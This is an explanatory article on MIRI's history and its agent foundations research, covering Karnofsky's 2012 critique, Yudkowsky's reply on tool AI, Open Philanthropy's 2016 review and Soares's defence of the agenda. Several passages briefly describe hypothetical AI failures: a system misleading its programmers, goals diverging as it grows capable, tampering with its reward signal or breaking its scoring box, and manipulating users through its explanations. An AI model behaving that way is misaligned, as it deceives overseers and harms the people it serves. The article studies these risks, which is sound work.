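# Open Philanthropy's reviews of MIRI's agent foundations research, and MIRI's later retreat from its research programmes

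## MIRI, its agent foundations research and the funder that reviewed it

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tries to prevent artificial intelligence smarter than humans from causing a catastrophe. For several years from 2013, it mainly did mathematical research, producing theorems and open problems about how an ideal reasoner should form beliefs and make decisions. In 2016 Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaker, had experts review some of this work. It had strong reservations afterwards and gave MIRI $500,000, having considered $1.5 million a year for two years. It later gave MIRI much more. MIRI moved its main effort to a different research programme in 2017, said in 2020 that this programme had largely failed, and in 2023 put policy and public communication ahead of research.

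AI alignment is the problem of making an AI system reliably pursue goals that are good for people, even in situations its designers never foresaw. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014), which sets out MIRI's agent foundations research programme, calls a smarter-than-human system "aligned" when it does this.

### From outreach to mathematics

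According to MIRI, Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it with Brian and Sabine Atkins in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, originally to make smarter-than-human AI arrive sooner. By 2003 Yudkowsky had realised that getting such a system to share human values would be a separate problem, and most of the institute's research shifted to that. Much of its work from 2006 to 2012 went into building an audience. Yudkowsky wrote a long series of blog posts on reasoning, morality and AI, which led to the community site LessWrong, and the institute ran the Singularity Summit, an annual conference on AI and other emerging technologies.

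The institute then gave up most of its outreach. According to MIRI's *2013 in Review*, it made the provisional decision in mid-2012, when Singularity University, a separate organisation, offered to take over the Summit. The sale closed that December. Because the two organisations' names were easy to confuse, the institute also agreed to change its own. On 30 January 2013 it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, with what MIRI (2013) described as "a singular focus on research". It had already handed its courses in rational thinking to a new organisation, the Center for Applied Rationality.

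In April, MIRI (2013) published a strategy statement that narrowed its focus again, to what it then called "Friendly AI math" (Friendly AI was the older term for an aligned system). It doubted that more outreach was worth much, since institutes at Oxford and Cambridge had begun doing the same job with prestige it could not match. MIRI preferred mathematics to philosophy or strategy partly for practical reasons. It was hard to hire people for good strategic research because few knew enough to do it, whereas a mathematician could work on a clearly stated problem without sharing MIRI's worries about AI. MIRI's evidence for this was one encouraging episode, in which the Fields medallist Timothy Gowers commented on a draft result within hours of its appearance on MIRI's blog.

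The new programme started small. MIRI planned workshops of four to eight people at about $5,000 each, and was in no hurry to hire. One staff researcher, Carl Shulman, still spent nearly all of 2013 on strategy. By the time of the 2016 review the budget had reached about $2 million a year.

Luke Muehlhauser ran the institute through this change, and Nate Soares, a former Google engineer, succeeded him in 2015, according to the wiki *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. Stewart (2024), in *April 2024 Newsletter*, explained that Soares had handed the chief executive's job to Malo Bourgon. Soares became president and still held that post in October 2026, when Gioino (2026) profiled him in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade*. MIRI's work has since changed, and MIRI (2025) described a communications team and a governance team, plus "a small amount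 of in-house technical alignment research".

### Open Philanthropy and its people

Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It became an independent organisation in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017), so the MIRI review took place while it was still a joint project. It took its name in 2014, and Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025) says that for most of the years since, the staff worked "primarily as outsourced staff for Good Ventures". Moskovitz and Tuna's money therefore funded nearly all of its grants in this period.

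Open Philanthropy changed its name to Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025, mainly because it had begun to advise many other donors. In the announcement, Coefficient Giving (2025) said it had helped Tuna and Moskovitz give away over $4 billion and had supported AI safety since 2015. MIRI was therefore among the early candidates for its AI safety funding.

In its write-up of the 2016 grant, Open Philanthropy explained that "we" meant three people: Holden Karnofsky, the executive director; Nick Beckstead, the program officer for scientific research, who led the investigation; and Daniel Dewey, the program officer for potential risks from advanced AI. Dewey spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's agenda, and in 2017 published his doubts about it under his own name. Karnofsky had a longer history with MIRI than either colleague. In *Thoughts on the singularity institute (SI)*, written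 while he was co-executive director of GiveWell, Karnofsky (2012) had criticised both MIRI's arguments and its competence.

The three relied on four advisers for technical judgement: Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei. Christiano had earlier worked with MIRI on its mathematics, and Olah and Amodei later helped found the AI company Anthropic. Open Philanthropy also commissioned reviews from seven computer science professors and one graduate student, and kept their names private.

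### Highly reliable agent design

MIRI's agent foundations agenda divides the alignment problem into three parts. One is to specify goals worth pursuing, or a way for a system to learn them. Another is to build systems that tolerate their designers' errors and accept correction. The largest is highly reliable agent design (HRAD), the search for exact, principled descriptions of how an AI system should reason and decide, leaving the speed of the calculations for later. Every result in the 2016 review belonged to HRAD. MIRI wanted such descriptions, roughly, because it thought that people who build a powerful system without understanding what it does will make unacceptably serious mistakes. Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs*, count HRAD among the most controversial and ambitious approaches to AI safety.

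Soares and Fallenstein list four topics under this heading. Each starts from a standard theory that works well until the reasoner has to deal with itself, its copies, or the limits of its computing power.

#### Induction from inside the world

Suppose a computer must predict the temperature of the room it stands in. The classical theory of ideal prediction, which Ray Solomonoff published in 1964, places such a predictor outside the world it studies. The predictor receives bits one at a time and considers every computable environment that could be producing them. It gives simpler environments more weight (roughly 2^−*n* for one that takes a program of *n* bits to describe) and discards those that the incoming bits contradict.

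A computer that predicts the temperature of the room it is in also changes that temperature, because its chips give off heat as it computes. Any correct model of the room must therefore include the computer making the prediction. A solution would have to say which possible worlds contain a given program, what "simple" means among those worlds, and how to score the program's performance. Soares and Fallenstein call this the problem of naturalized induction, and they had no answer to it in 2014.

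Goals raise a related difficulty. Suppose a system's goal is to produce diamond, defined as a certain arrangement of atoms. If its best model of the world is based on quantum physics and doesn't treat atoms as basic objects, the system needs a way to identify diamond in that model.

#### Decision theory

Two copies of one program play a prisoner's dilemma, in which each must cooperate or defect without seeing the other's move. If both cooperate, each gets 2 points; if both defect, each gets 1; if only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets nothing. A program that uses ordinary causal reasoning compares its options while holding the other player's move fixed. Defecting then gains it a point whatever the other copy does (3 instead of 2, or 1 instead of 0), so both copies defect and each gets 1.

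But the copies run the same code on the same input, so they cannot act differently. Cooperating therefore earns 2 points and defecting earns 1.

The answer is easy in this case, but the general rule behind it is hard to find. A deterministic program takes exactly one action. Asking what would have happened if it had taken the other one means imagining that a fixed calculation came out differently, and then deciding what else would change as a result. The action of an identical copy presumably would. It is less clear whether the same holds for a program that runs the same algorithm in another programming language, or one that makes the same choice only 98% of the time. Soares and Fallenstein knew of no satisfactory theory, though they pointed to a 2014 result by Bárász and colleagues, in which programs that can read each other's source code cooperate without leaving themselves open to exploitation.

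#### Logical uncertainty

The definition of pi fixes the digit in position 10^100, but calculating that digit is far beyond any computer. A sensible reasoner would say it has a one in ten chance of being a 7. Standard probability theory allows only 0 or 1 as the answer, because it assumes a reasoner who knows every logical consequence of what it believes.

That is common sense for a single digit, but a general method is much harder to find because mathematical statements constrain one another. Exactly one of the ten statements "the digit is 0", "the digit is 1" and so on is true, so their probabilities should add up to 1. There are infinitely many connections of this kind, and a reasoner with limited time will never find most of them. It needs a set of starting probabilities, and it needs to keep its probabilities consistent with the connections it has found and improve them as it finds more.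 Hutter and colleagues described an attractive set of starting probabilities in 2013, but Sawin and Demski proved the same year that no computation can approximate it.

Logical uncertainty matters beyond pi because it also arises when anything works out the consequences of a plan or guesses what software will do before running it. Four of the five results that Open Philanthropy examined in 2016 dealt with logical uncertainty.

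#### Reflective reasoning

A program that must approve a more capable version of itself as its replacement cannot check in advance everything the new version would do. If it could, the new version would be no smarter than the old one. MIRI calls reasoning under this restriction Vingean reflection, after the writer Vernor Vinge, who stressed how hard it is for people to predict agents smarter than themselves.

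The program therefore has to reason in general terms that the successor acts only on what it can prove, and that whatever it can prove is true. If the successor uses the same axioms as the program, the second step requires the program to show that its own proofs are reliable. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, however, a consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. Löb's theorem adds that such a system can prove "if *S* is provable, then *S* is true" only for statements *S* that it can already prove, which does not help with a successor's unknown future conclusions.

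One crude workaround is to let the program approve only successors with weaker axioms, but then each generation can prove less than the one before. Soares and Fallenstein report partial solutions in simplified models. They concede that practical systems will have to rely on uncertain reasoning rather than strict proof, but say that many of the same obstacles reappear in early versions of probabilistic logic.

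### Why the work was hard to judge

A competent mathematician can check whether a proof is correct and say whether it looks difficult. Judging whether the theorem would make any future AI system safer also requires a considered view of how advanced AI might go wrong. In 2013, MIRI hoped that mathematicians would take up its problems without caring about AI risk, but that would not have helped with this second judgment. In 2016, very few people had both the mathematical knowledge and the considered view of AI risk that a reviewer needed.

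Open Philanthropy gave much the same explanation. MIRI's priorities were unusual, its work often didn't fit within a specific academic subfield, and few people clearly had the context to evaluate it. For example, Open Philanthropy found only one external reviewer for the one paper on reflective reasoning, which was about using a computer proof system to reason about that same system. It found two for each of the other papers it sent out.

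MIRI also worked outside academia, with little contact with mainstream departments and, apart from one recent hire, very little hands-on experience of machine learning. A funder assessing a university group can rely on the judgement of the people who hired and promoted its members, but Open Philanthropy had little evidence of that kind for MIRI. The outsiders who understood the agenda best tended to have worked with MIRI. Christiano was one of them, and Open Philanthropy asked for papers by newer staff partly to avoid asking him to judge his own collaborations.

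### Timeline, 2012–2026

- 11 May 2012: Karnofsky publishes his critique of the Singularity Institute.
- January–April 2013: The institute takes the name MIRI and turns to full-time technical research.
- 2014: Soares and Fallenstein write the agent foundations agenda.
- 2016: MIRI announces a second agenda, on machine learning, in May; Open Philanthropy completes its review and grants $500,000.
- 2017: MIRI begins a new, engineering-heavy set of research directions; Dewey publishes his doubts about HRAD; Open Philanthropy makes a larger grant.
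- December 2020: MIRI says that the research push it began in 2017 has largely failed.
- 2023: MIRI puts policy and communications ahead of research.
- 14 June 2024: MIRI announces in its *June 2024 Newsletter* (2024) that the agent foundations team will leave at the end of the month.
- 2025: Yudkowsky and Soares publish *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September; Open Philanthropy becomes Coefficient Giving in November.
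- June 2026: MIRI reports a $10 million donation from Moskovitz in *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026).

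## Holden Karnofsky's 2012 critique and the replies to it

Karnofsky had known of the Singularity Institute for about five years when he criticised it at length on LessWrong in May 2012. In June 2010 he wrote on GiveWell's blog that AI carried "enormous risks and upsides" and deserved serious discussion, but that the institute was not a strong opportunity for donors. People kept asking GiveWell to evaluate it anyway. By 2012 GiveWell was willing to consider charities of any kind, so Karnofsky explained why it still did not plan to recommend this one.

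Karnofsky wrote the critique in his own name, and GiveWell backed its conclusion but not necessarily each argument. He thanked several people for comments on a draft, including Nick Beckstead, Dario Amodei and Cari Tuna, who all also appear in the account of the 2016 grant. Before publication, Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director, also saw the draft and agreed with much of it.

### Three objections to the institute's argument

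The institute was concerned with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Karnofsky took to mean a computer vastly more intelligent than humans in every relevant way. The institute hoped to give such a system a "Friendly" utility function. A utility function is a formula that scores possible outcomes, and the system acts to maximise the score.

Karnofsky's first objection was that any AGI built to maximise a set of goals would be extraordinarily dangerous. He put the chance of catastrophe above 90% even if the institute had a formal argument that the goals were safe and got 100 brilliant and experienced people to check it. The formula for the goals might fail to capture what the programmers meant, or capture it exactly and have terrible consequences that nobody foresaw. The system's model of the world might also be wrong in a way that showed only after the system had changed a lot of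 that world. Karnofsky admitted that he had no tight argument for the number. He based it on the intuition that complex plans usually fail when people can't test and adjust them, and switching on an all-powerful maximiser would give them no chance to do so.

The second objection was that the institute ignored the difference between a "tool" and an "agent". Google Maps scores possible routes and displays the best one, which the driver is free to reject. Karnofsky described the two kinds of program like this:

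- An agent calculates which action *A* would maximise some quantity *P*, given data *D*, and then carries out *A*.
- A tool does the same calculation, and then displays *A* along with its likely consequences and other actions that score well.

Karnofsky saw no reason to expect a tool to deceive its users, because its instructions don't include maximising anything in the world. He distinguished it from an "Oracle", a system with its own goals that people confine and question. Since nearly all existing software could run as a tool, he thought AGI probably could too. He argued that people could then use a very capable tool to work out safe goals for an agent, which would make earlier theory obsolete, and that a programmer reckless enough to launch an agent anyway would probably not apply the institute's theory. It bothered him that the institute had published almost nothing on the distinction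 between tools and agents. It seemed to assume that AGI would be an agent, and so to encourage the more dangerous design.

His third objection was that the institute's scenario was "conjunctive", meaning that it needed many separate claims to be true at once. (To give an example that is not Karnofsky's, five independent claims that are each 80% likely have only a 33% chance of all being true.) He argued that safety theory written in 2012 would matter only if AGI arrived in a sudden jump, before specialised AI had changed the world beyond recognition. He compared some of the work to designing Facebook before the Internet existed. He also suggested that safety might develop along with ability. For example, engineers judged how intelligent Apple's assistant Siri was by how much it helped people. He thought it over 90% likely that the distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would turn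 out to be meaningless, irrelevant or unimportant.

Supporters often told Karnofsky that the stakes justified a donation even at a tiny chance of success. He rejected this as a form of "Pascal's Mugging", an argument in which a minute probability of an enormous payoff overrides everything else, and noted that the institute's leading figures rejected such arguments too. He considered reducing extinction risks a promising cause, but he advised donors to set money aside for it in a separate fund instead of giving to the institute. He argued that withholding money would serve the institute's own mission better, partly because of the incentive it created and partly because the institute's approach seemed likely to increase the danger.

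### Yudkowsky on tool AI

In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, Yudkowsky (2012) dealt with the second objection and, briefly, the 90% figure in the first. He objected that "show people the plan" sounds simple only in English. He did not claim that tools were as dangerous as agents, and in a comment under Karnofsky's post he allowed for some difference in safety.

The first difficulty is finding a plan to show. Even Google Maps can't check every possible route, and a system looking for a cure for cancer has far more options, so it has to invent promising candidates. Yudkowsky gave the example of the Rubik's Cube. Researchers needed about 30 years of mathematics and programming to find a method that solves any position in at most 20 moves. A planner that improved on such results would have to do original research and write its own code, so it would be very different from a fixed program that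 ranks routes.

Explaining the plan is no easier. A chess computer's full reason for a move is a tree of billions of possible continuations. If a system proposes a DNA sequence and predicts that the resulting protein will cure cancer, people may be unable to check the prediction. Designers would therefore want the system to choose explanations that people understand, but it would then be choosing its words for their effect on the user. In an example Yudkowsky borrowed from a LessWrong commenter, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the system replies that death is certain and near. The patient despairs and commits suicide, which makes the forecast true and ends the disease at no cost.

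So building a safe tool would take much the same expertise as building a safe agent, and Yudkowsky wanted the institute to have people with that expertise. He also denied that the institute had been negligent, since prominent AI researchers such as John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky had not seen tool AI as the obvious answer either. Most software also acts without waiting for a person's approval. Cars adjust their own fuel mix, for example, and trading programs place orders within microseconds.

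Yudkowsky questioned the 90% figure, asking how Karnofsky could know in advance that 100 careful experts would miss something when human values are only finitely complicated. He said he had never expected a proof to guarantee safety. In his view, proving that a system keeps its goals when it rewrites itself would mean only that the system might work, but without any proofs disaster was certain.

The two men made the most progress in the comments, where Karnofsky proposed a test case based on AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical description of an ideal agent, which builds on Solomonoff's theory of prediction. Karnofsky suggested a program that would calculate AIXI's best policy, print it in readable form and answer questions about its effects, but never carry out the policy. People would adjust the program until its policy looked safe.

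Yudkowsky replied that AIXI can only have goals about its own sense data, such as a reward signal. Nobody knew how to give it a goal about the outside world without fixing in advance how it represented that world. This was unsolved even for a goal as simple as making gliders, a type of moving pattern, in a toy universe such as Conway's Game of Life. AIXI's models of the world could also take any form, so no simple printing routine would make them readable.

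Karnofsky agreed that this sounded hard in the abstract, but said programmers overcame similar problems all the time. He gave the example of Google Maps, which has limited inputs and unreadable internal calculations but still displays routes in a usable way. Yudkowsky thought the analogy was worthless because AI does not develop from ordinary software. He suggested training a neural network and then asking it why it had classified something the way it did.

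Yudkowsky had the stronger technical arguments. The tool idea was much less well specified than Karnofsky had made it sound. But at the end Karnofsky was still asking why AGI should require proofs before anyone ran it, when other software improves through trial and error. Yudkowsky's replies about AIXI don't settle that question.

### Muehlhauser on the organisation

In the second half of the critique, Karnofsky made six complaints about the institute's competence. A LessWrong user reprinted them for separate discussion in *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute critique* (2012). *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute* (Muehlhauser, 2012) appeared two months after Karnofsky's post and responded to it point by point. The table also draws on Muehlhauser's comments under Karnofsky's post.

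| Karnofsky's complaint | Muehlhauser's answer |
|---|---|
| The institute had written a vast amount without clearly answering the three objections. | Largely conceded. Its arguments were often vague, and clear write-ups took resources it lacked. |
| It had few impressive endorsements, and well-known supporters such as Peter Thiel seemed to disagree with its views. | Largely conceded. It had not tried very hard to get endorsements. |
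| It avoided tests of itself, such as aiming for achievements that outsiders would recognise. | Partly conceded. Tests were worth having, but forecasts 30 years ahead get no quick feedback and commercial products would be a distraction. |
| It believed its people were unusually rational, without good evidence. | Disputed in part. Success is a poor measure of rationality, but he and his colleagues had often overestimated their own. |
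| It spent most of its time on things other than AI or safety theory. | Defended. Until recently it lacked the money and public interest to form a research team, so it had to build a movement first. |
| It lost $118,803 to theft in 2009, against a budget of $541,080 for the year. | Conceded. It had since consolidated its bank accounts, and three or four people checked them regularly. |

One project that staff described when Karnofsky (2011) interviewed them illustrates the fifth complaint. It was a panel of experts to make sense of research on subjects such as diet.

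Muehlhauser was harsher about the institute's past in the comments under Karnofsky's post than in his formal reply. He listed basics that it had neglected for years, including a donor database, a strategic plan and proper bookkeeping, and noted that they were all in *Nonprofits for Dummies*. Yudkowsky wrote there that he had known he could not run the organisation himself, and that the people he had hoped would run it had not managed to either.

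Muehlhauser conceded much less about the case for the institute's mission. He argued that if tool AI was no safer, the first objection amounted to the claim that Friendly AI theory could reduce the risk but not eliminate it, which the institute had always accepted. Karnofsky disagreed, saying that there might be safer approaches nobody had thought of yet. He seems right, since his worry about untested theory does not depend on tools being safe.

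Muehlhauser replied to the third objection that the institute wanted a team that could work out which research would matter as AI developed, and was not betting on one scenario. Karnofsky answered that an organisation with a broader mission needs to be more impressive, because donors have fewer specific results to judge it by.

### What the institute changed

Neither reply credits the critique with any organisational reform. Muehlhauser said he had accepted many of the complaints and begun work on them before Karnofsky published. He had joined the staff in September 2011 and said most of the improvements dated from then. He did blame some of Karnofsky's misunderstandings on the institute's failure to explain itself clearly, and offered his reply as part of the remedy. The institute's shift from outreach to research in 2012 and 2013 fits Karnofsky's fifth complaint, but that is weak evidence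 that the complaint caused it, which matters when 2012 is compared with 2016.

The agent foundations agenda had not yet been published when Karnofsky wrote his critique in 2012, so he could not have been criticising it and had no theorems to assess. In October 2013, according to Open Philanthropy's *conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), Yudkowsky was still planning to describe a set of open problems, perhaps in a first draft on Facebook. The critique bears on the later agenda only indirectly. Karnofsky's doubts about theory without experiments apply to it. Yudkowsky's problem of giving AIXI a goal about the outside world is also relevant, since Soares and Fallenstein later posed it with diamond in place of gliders.

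### Karnofsky's change of mind

By 2016 Karnofsky was making AI risk a major priority at Open Philanthropy. He explained the reversal that September in a blog post, *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016), and more fully in *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* (2016).

In 2012 Karnofsky reasoned that if the institute's arguments were good, people with relevant expertise would have endorsed them. Hardly any had, so he thought they probably knew of a strong counterargument, and his best guess was that it concerned the difference between tools and agents. After he moved to San Francisco in 2013, he met more people who worked on AI and came to think that their colleagues mostly had no counterargument, and were either uninterested in the subject or reluctant to discuss it for fear of looking unserious.

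Karnofsky's views shifted most after the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014. Karnofsky found the book's message very similar to MIRI's and expected AI researchers to ignore or ridicule it, but it received a good deal of praise. Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, agreed that the alignment problem was real. Karnofsky did not find the published criticisms convincing, and he saw no AI researcher use the tool argument. Reports from a safety conference in Puerto Rico in early 2015 persuaded him that the hidden counterargument did not exist. He concluded that no academic field was "the locus of relevant expertise" on these risks, and that nobody had clearly thought about them more than Bostrom or MIRI's staff.

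Technical developments also changed Karnofsky's view. Deep learning produces neural networks whose workings are hard to understand. Reinforcement learning, which trains a system through rewards, seemed to make an effective agent easier to build than an effective tool. In 2012 Yudkowsky had raised the problem of understanding an AI's workings, but Karnofsky had thought it unlikely to be a serious obstacle until he saw the excitement around these methods. He still thought the tool approach had some chance of working.

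He also listed smaller influences. MIRI had become better run and more focused. He had grown more sympathetic to speculative, long-term projects and to effective altruism, the movement that tries to do as much good as possible with the resources it has. A January 2014 conversation with Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky about existential risk helped convince him that MIRI's staff did not rely on tiny probabilities. His social circle had changed (he shared a house with Beckstead), though he called that a relatively minor factor. He did not feel that he should have changed his mind much sooner, because he had needed new evidence to do so.

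Karnofsky also gave up part of his third objection. In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), he said he had previously given weight to the argument that AI would change too much for present safety work to be relevant. He now saw at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years. *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016) defines this roughly as AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Conversations about open technical problems had also convinced him that useful work was possible regardless of when transformative AI arrived.

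Karnofsky did not withdraw the first objection. He agreed that the problem was real, but that did not commit him to MIRI's way of solving it. Most of the technical problems he listed in 2016 concerned machine learning, such as how to stop a system from tampering with its own reward signal. One was close to MIRI's work: gaining a better theoretical understanding of what properties powerful AI systems should have.

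## MIRI's case for agent foundations research

Open Philanthropy's staff found it hard to say exactly why MIRI thought its research mattered. They drafted several detailed versions of the case, but felt that these neither captured MIRI's views well nor persuaded anyone on the staff. In 2017 Daniel Dewey settled for a simpler version, in wording that came from him and Karnofsky:

1. Advanced AI will have a huge effect on the world, and people may be unable to step in once a system is capable enough.
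2. Designers who lack a satisfying description of how an AI system should reason and decide will probably make many mistakes.
3. Even a minor design mistake is likely to leave the system catastrophically misaligned.
4. Without such a description, therefore, a catastrophe is likely. Designers should aim to understand deeply what they are building, and the description is the place to start.
5. The case doesn't rest on any particular way in which AI might fail. Deep understanding is valuable because it guards against problems that nobody has thought of.

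Dewey compared this to basic science. Researchers such as Faraday, Einstein and Turing started out dissatisfied with the explanations they had, and found important truths that would have been hard to predict.

### Soares's corrections

Nate Soares thought steps 2 and 3 were a decent summary of MIRI's reasons, but he reworded step 3. He expected that designers could make many mistakes early on that would look small but leave the finished system extremely hard to align. His example was the programming language C, which marks the end of a piece of text with a zero byte instead of storing the text's length at the start. That looked like a minor choice in the early 1970s, but a program that misjudges where a text ends can overwrite other parts of memory, and this was still a major source of security holes decades later.

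Soares did not think the code had to be free of bugs or come with a proof of safety. He thought a system with a serious design flaw would most likely not work, though it might also be misaligned in a way its developers could easily see. When he imagined a careful team failing, he mostly pictured it getting stuck, either because it couldn't build the system at all or because it could tell the system was misaligned but couldn't fix it in a reasonable time.

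This is more plausible than step 3 as Dewey wrote it, but it leaves a gap in the argument. A team that can see the problem can keep its system switched off. For a catastrophe to follow, someone has to run the system anyway, or a less careful group has to build a similar one.

Soares also wanted step 5 to put less emphasis on unforeseen problems. MIRI chose its topics with several foreseeable kinds of failure in mind. For example, a system might have reasons to mislead its programmers, or its goal might match theirs while it was weak but diverge as it became more capable. But he denied that each research problem was meant to prevent one particular failure. When Dewey asked for examples, Soares said that MIRI expected work on its problems to help "in a gestalt way" with many failures at once, a reply that Rice and Manheim later quoted as a statement of MIRI's main case. Better theories of counterfactual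 reasoning, for instance, would help people understand the first very capable systems in general, which would make deception and unstable goals easier to deal with.

This answer is coherent, but it makes progress hard to measure, because nobody can name a specific failure and check whether a given theorem prevents it. MIRI's researchers accepted this. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) compared agent foundations to science and most other alignment research to engineering. They were following their curiosity and confusion, and mostly didn't try to link research problems to particular failures.

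### Why testing would not be enough

MIRI's standard example of the limits of testing was an experiment Bird and Layzell published in 2002. They used a genetic algorithm, which tries out many designs and recombines the best, to produce a circuit that would generate an oscillating signal. One resulting circuit did not use the capacitors, which a human engineer would have considered essential. Instead, its tracks acted as a radio antenna, and it amplified the signal they picked up from a nearby computer. If the researchers had tested their algorithm only in simulation, they would probably have left out radio waves and never seen this result.

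Soares and Fallenstein concluded that extensive testing alone could not justify trusting a system smarter than its designers. The designers would also need to know precisely what problem the system was meant to solve, and why this system could be expected to solve it. Nobody can explain why a system should be expected to solve the problem until that system exists, but the agent foundations agenda was an attempt to work out in advance precisely what the problem is.

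In an essay for MIRI (2015), Soares used probability theory to show how such knowledge might help. Researchers could probably have got a long way with neural networks without the theory, but they would have had no way to spot certain faults, such as a prior probability of zero. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by a factor that depends on the evidence, so a system that starts by giving a hypothesis a probability of zero can never learn that it is true. Someone who knows the theory can look for such zeros before running the system. MIRI thought that similarly large parts of the theory of AI were still missing.

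### Starting with an unlimited computer

MIRI's researchers looked for the missing parts by asking what they would still be unable to do if the task were far easier. Soares suggested imagining a computer the size of Jupiter and a very simple goal, such as making as much diamond as possible.

Many AI problems become solvable in principle under these conditions. Suppose a program receives pictures and questions about them from a box, which then scores its answers. With enough computing power, the program could weigh every possible hypothesis about how the box works, as Solomonoff's ideal predictor does with its environment. It could then give the answers expected to score highest under the hypotheses that fit the evidence so far.

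The method is far too slow to use, but it shows that people understand what they are trying to approximate. It also requires an indestructible box, because otherwise the highest-scoring plan would very likely be to break the box open and change the scoring.

Nobody knew how to write a program for making diamonds, even one too slow to be practical. Yudkowsky had raised this difficulty about AIXI with Karnofsky in 2012. Nothing supplies the program with a score for the amount of diamond it makes, and although the program has access to the predictions of each of its hypotheses about the world, it has no way to find carbon atoms in them.

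MIRI then kept only the problems that mathematicians could start on immediately and that ordinary AI research was unlikely to solve. It also left out any problem that people could safely hand over to an AI later. Most questions about reliable reasoning couldn't be safely handed over, because an unreliable reasoner can't be trusted to design a reliable one.

Soares defended the method with the history of computer chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that a famous chess-playing machine must be a hoax, because each step of a calculating machine follows necessarily from the one before, whereas no chess move follows necessarily from the last. The machine was a hoax, but Poe was wrong to think that no machine could play chess. In 1950 Claude Shannon described how a computer could play perfectly by searching the tree of all possible continuations. No computer can search the whole tree, and Deep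 Blue, the program that beat the world champion, did not come for another 46 years. But Soares thought that someone who knew only what Poe knew would not have been ready to start writing a practical chess program.

He added other cases in which theory came early, including Turing and Church's work on computation before computers existed. These are all successes, so they don't show how often such attempts fail. Soares and Fallenstein conceded that in many fields the application came first, but argued that this order is too dangerous when mistakes could cost lives.

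Readers raised some good objections in the comments under the essay *MIRI's Approach*. One reader, jacob_cannell, said that modern machine learning resembled computer graphics, a field full of approximations that people compare by experiment and hardly ever by proof. Soares replied that MIRI wasn't looking for exact solutions either. He said that in the 1970s the builders of expert systems (programs that reason from hand-written rules) could also have concluded that their field would always depend on complicated rules of thumb. By his account, Judea Pearl and others then worked out how to represent uncertain knowledge as a network of probabilities, which made a whole class of improvised methods obsolete. jacob_cannell answered that Pearl's networks had displaced expert systems in only a few areas, whereas neural networks were now displacing them almost everywhere.

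Another commenter thought that assuming unlimited computing power might lead researchers to the wrong problem. An unlimited machine can keep one complete model of the world, so researchers worry about how to find carbon atoms in it. A real machine would have to switch between rough and detailed models, and anyone who built a generally intelligent one would need to make those models fit together. In that case ordinary AI research would solve the problem, and by MIRI's criteria it should not have been on the list. I think only later AI research could settle this objection.

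The approach also has a practical drawback, which the article *unbounded analysis* describes as its classic pitfall. Nobody can run a program that needs unlimited computing power, so some mistakes that a test run would expose are more likely to go unnoticed.

### Following a gap

When MIRI found something it couldn't do even in principle, it tried to understand the cause, whether or not the symptom had an easy workaround. Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers*, gave the example of a program that must trust its successors. Gödel's and Löb's theorems are an obstacle to this, but designers can get around it by adding axioms that let the program approve any fixed number of generations, such as a million. Soares agreed that this helped in a sense. But MIRI had no plans to run such a program and wanted to know why its best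 models of reasoning broke down when applied to themselves.

He compared this to tugging on a loose thread, and said that choosing the thread depended largely on mathematical intuition, which he found very hard to pass on. A funder who didn't share MIRI's intuitions therefore had little basis for judging them, but he hoped that outsiders would find this easier as MIRI built up a record of solving its problems or failing to.

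### Why MIRI used logic

Much of MIRI's work was about systems that prove theorems, though Soares said advanced AI almost certainly wouldn't work that way. MIRI used logic because mathematicians already had a large body of theory for handling statements such as "this program outputs 7", which made logical sentences the simplest setting for studying logical uncertainty. MIRI would have been happy to switch to better tools.

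Soares also described the whole AI problem in these terms. Suppose a number encodes each action a system could take next, and a function *f* scores how good the universe would be after that action. The system has to find a number that makes *f* large. The definition of *f* may fix every score, but the system can't calculate them all, so it has to estimate them under logical uncertainty. It also needs a decision theory to choose the right *f*, because *f* has to score even the actions the system will never take.

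One of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers objected that real systems would reason by rules of thumb. Soares replied that a rule of thumb usually approximates some ideal method, and if the ideal method fails, the approximation probably won't work well either. He also didn't think it mattered much whether people used the system as an agent or as a tool, a distinction Karnofsky had stressed in 2012.

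Soares conceded more about the specific obstacle from Gödel's theorem. When another review suggested that a reasoner using principled probabilities wouldn't run into similar trouble, he agreed, noting that humans more or less manage to trust themselves. MIRI wanted to turn that intuition into mathematics. That is a reasonable aim, but it means the logical obstacle was not itself a prediction of how real AI would fail.

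### The two beliefs behind the disagreement

Soares thought MIRI and the technical advisers agreed on the important point that, by default, people were unlikely to have a deep, principled understanding of how the first smarter-than-human systems would reason. He traced most of the difference in their research priorities to two other questions.

One was how hard it would be to align such a system without that understanding. Soares was much more pessimistic about this than he thought the advisers were. He did not think developers needed that understanding to make AI powerful, and said in 2017 that he would have been noticeably less worried if they did, because they would then have had to acquire it along the way. Soares and Fallenstein had similarly argued that ordinary causal reasoning might be good enough to produce a smarter-than-human system, so researchers might never be forced to find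 a better decision theory.

The other question was how far basic research could change which kind of transformative AI came first. Soares had in mind a change as large as the one from expert systems to deep learning. He hoped for a new approach to AI in which designers could understand their systems' abstract reasoning much more easily, and he gave dedicated research a better chance of producing one than the advisers did.

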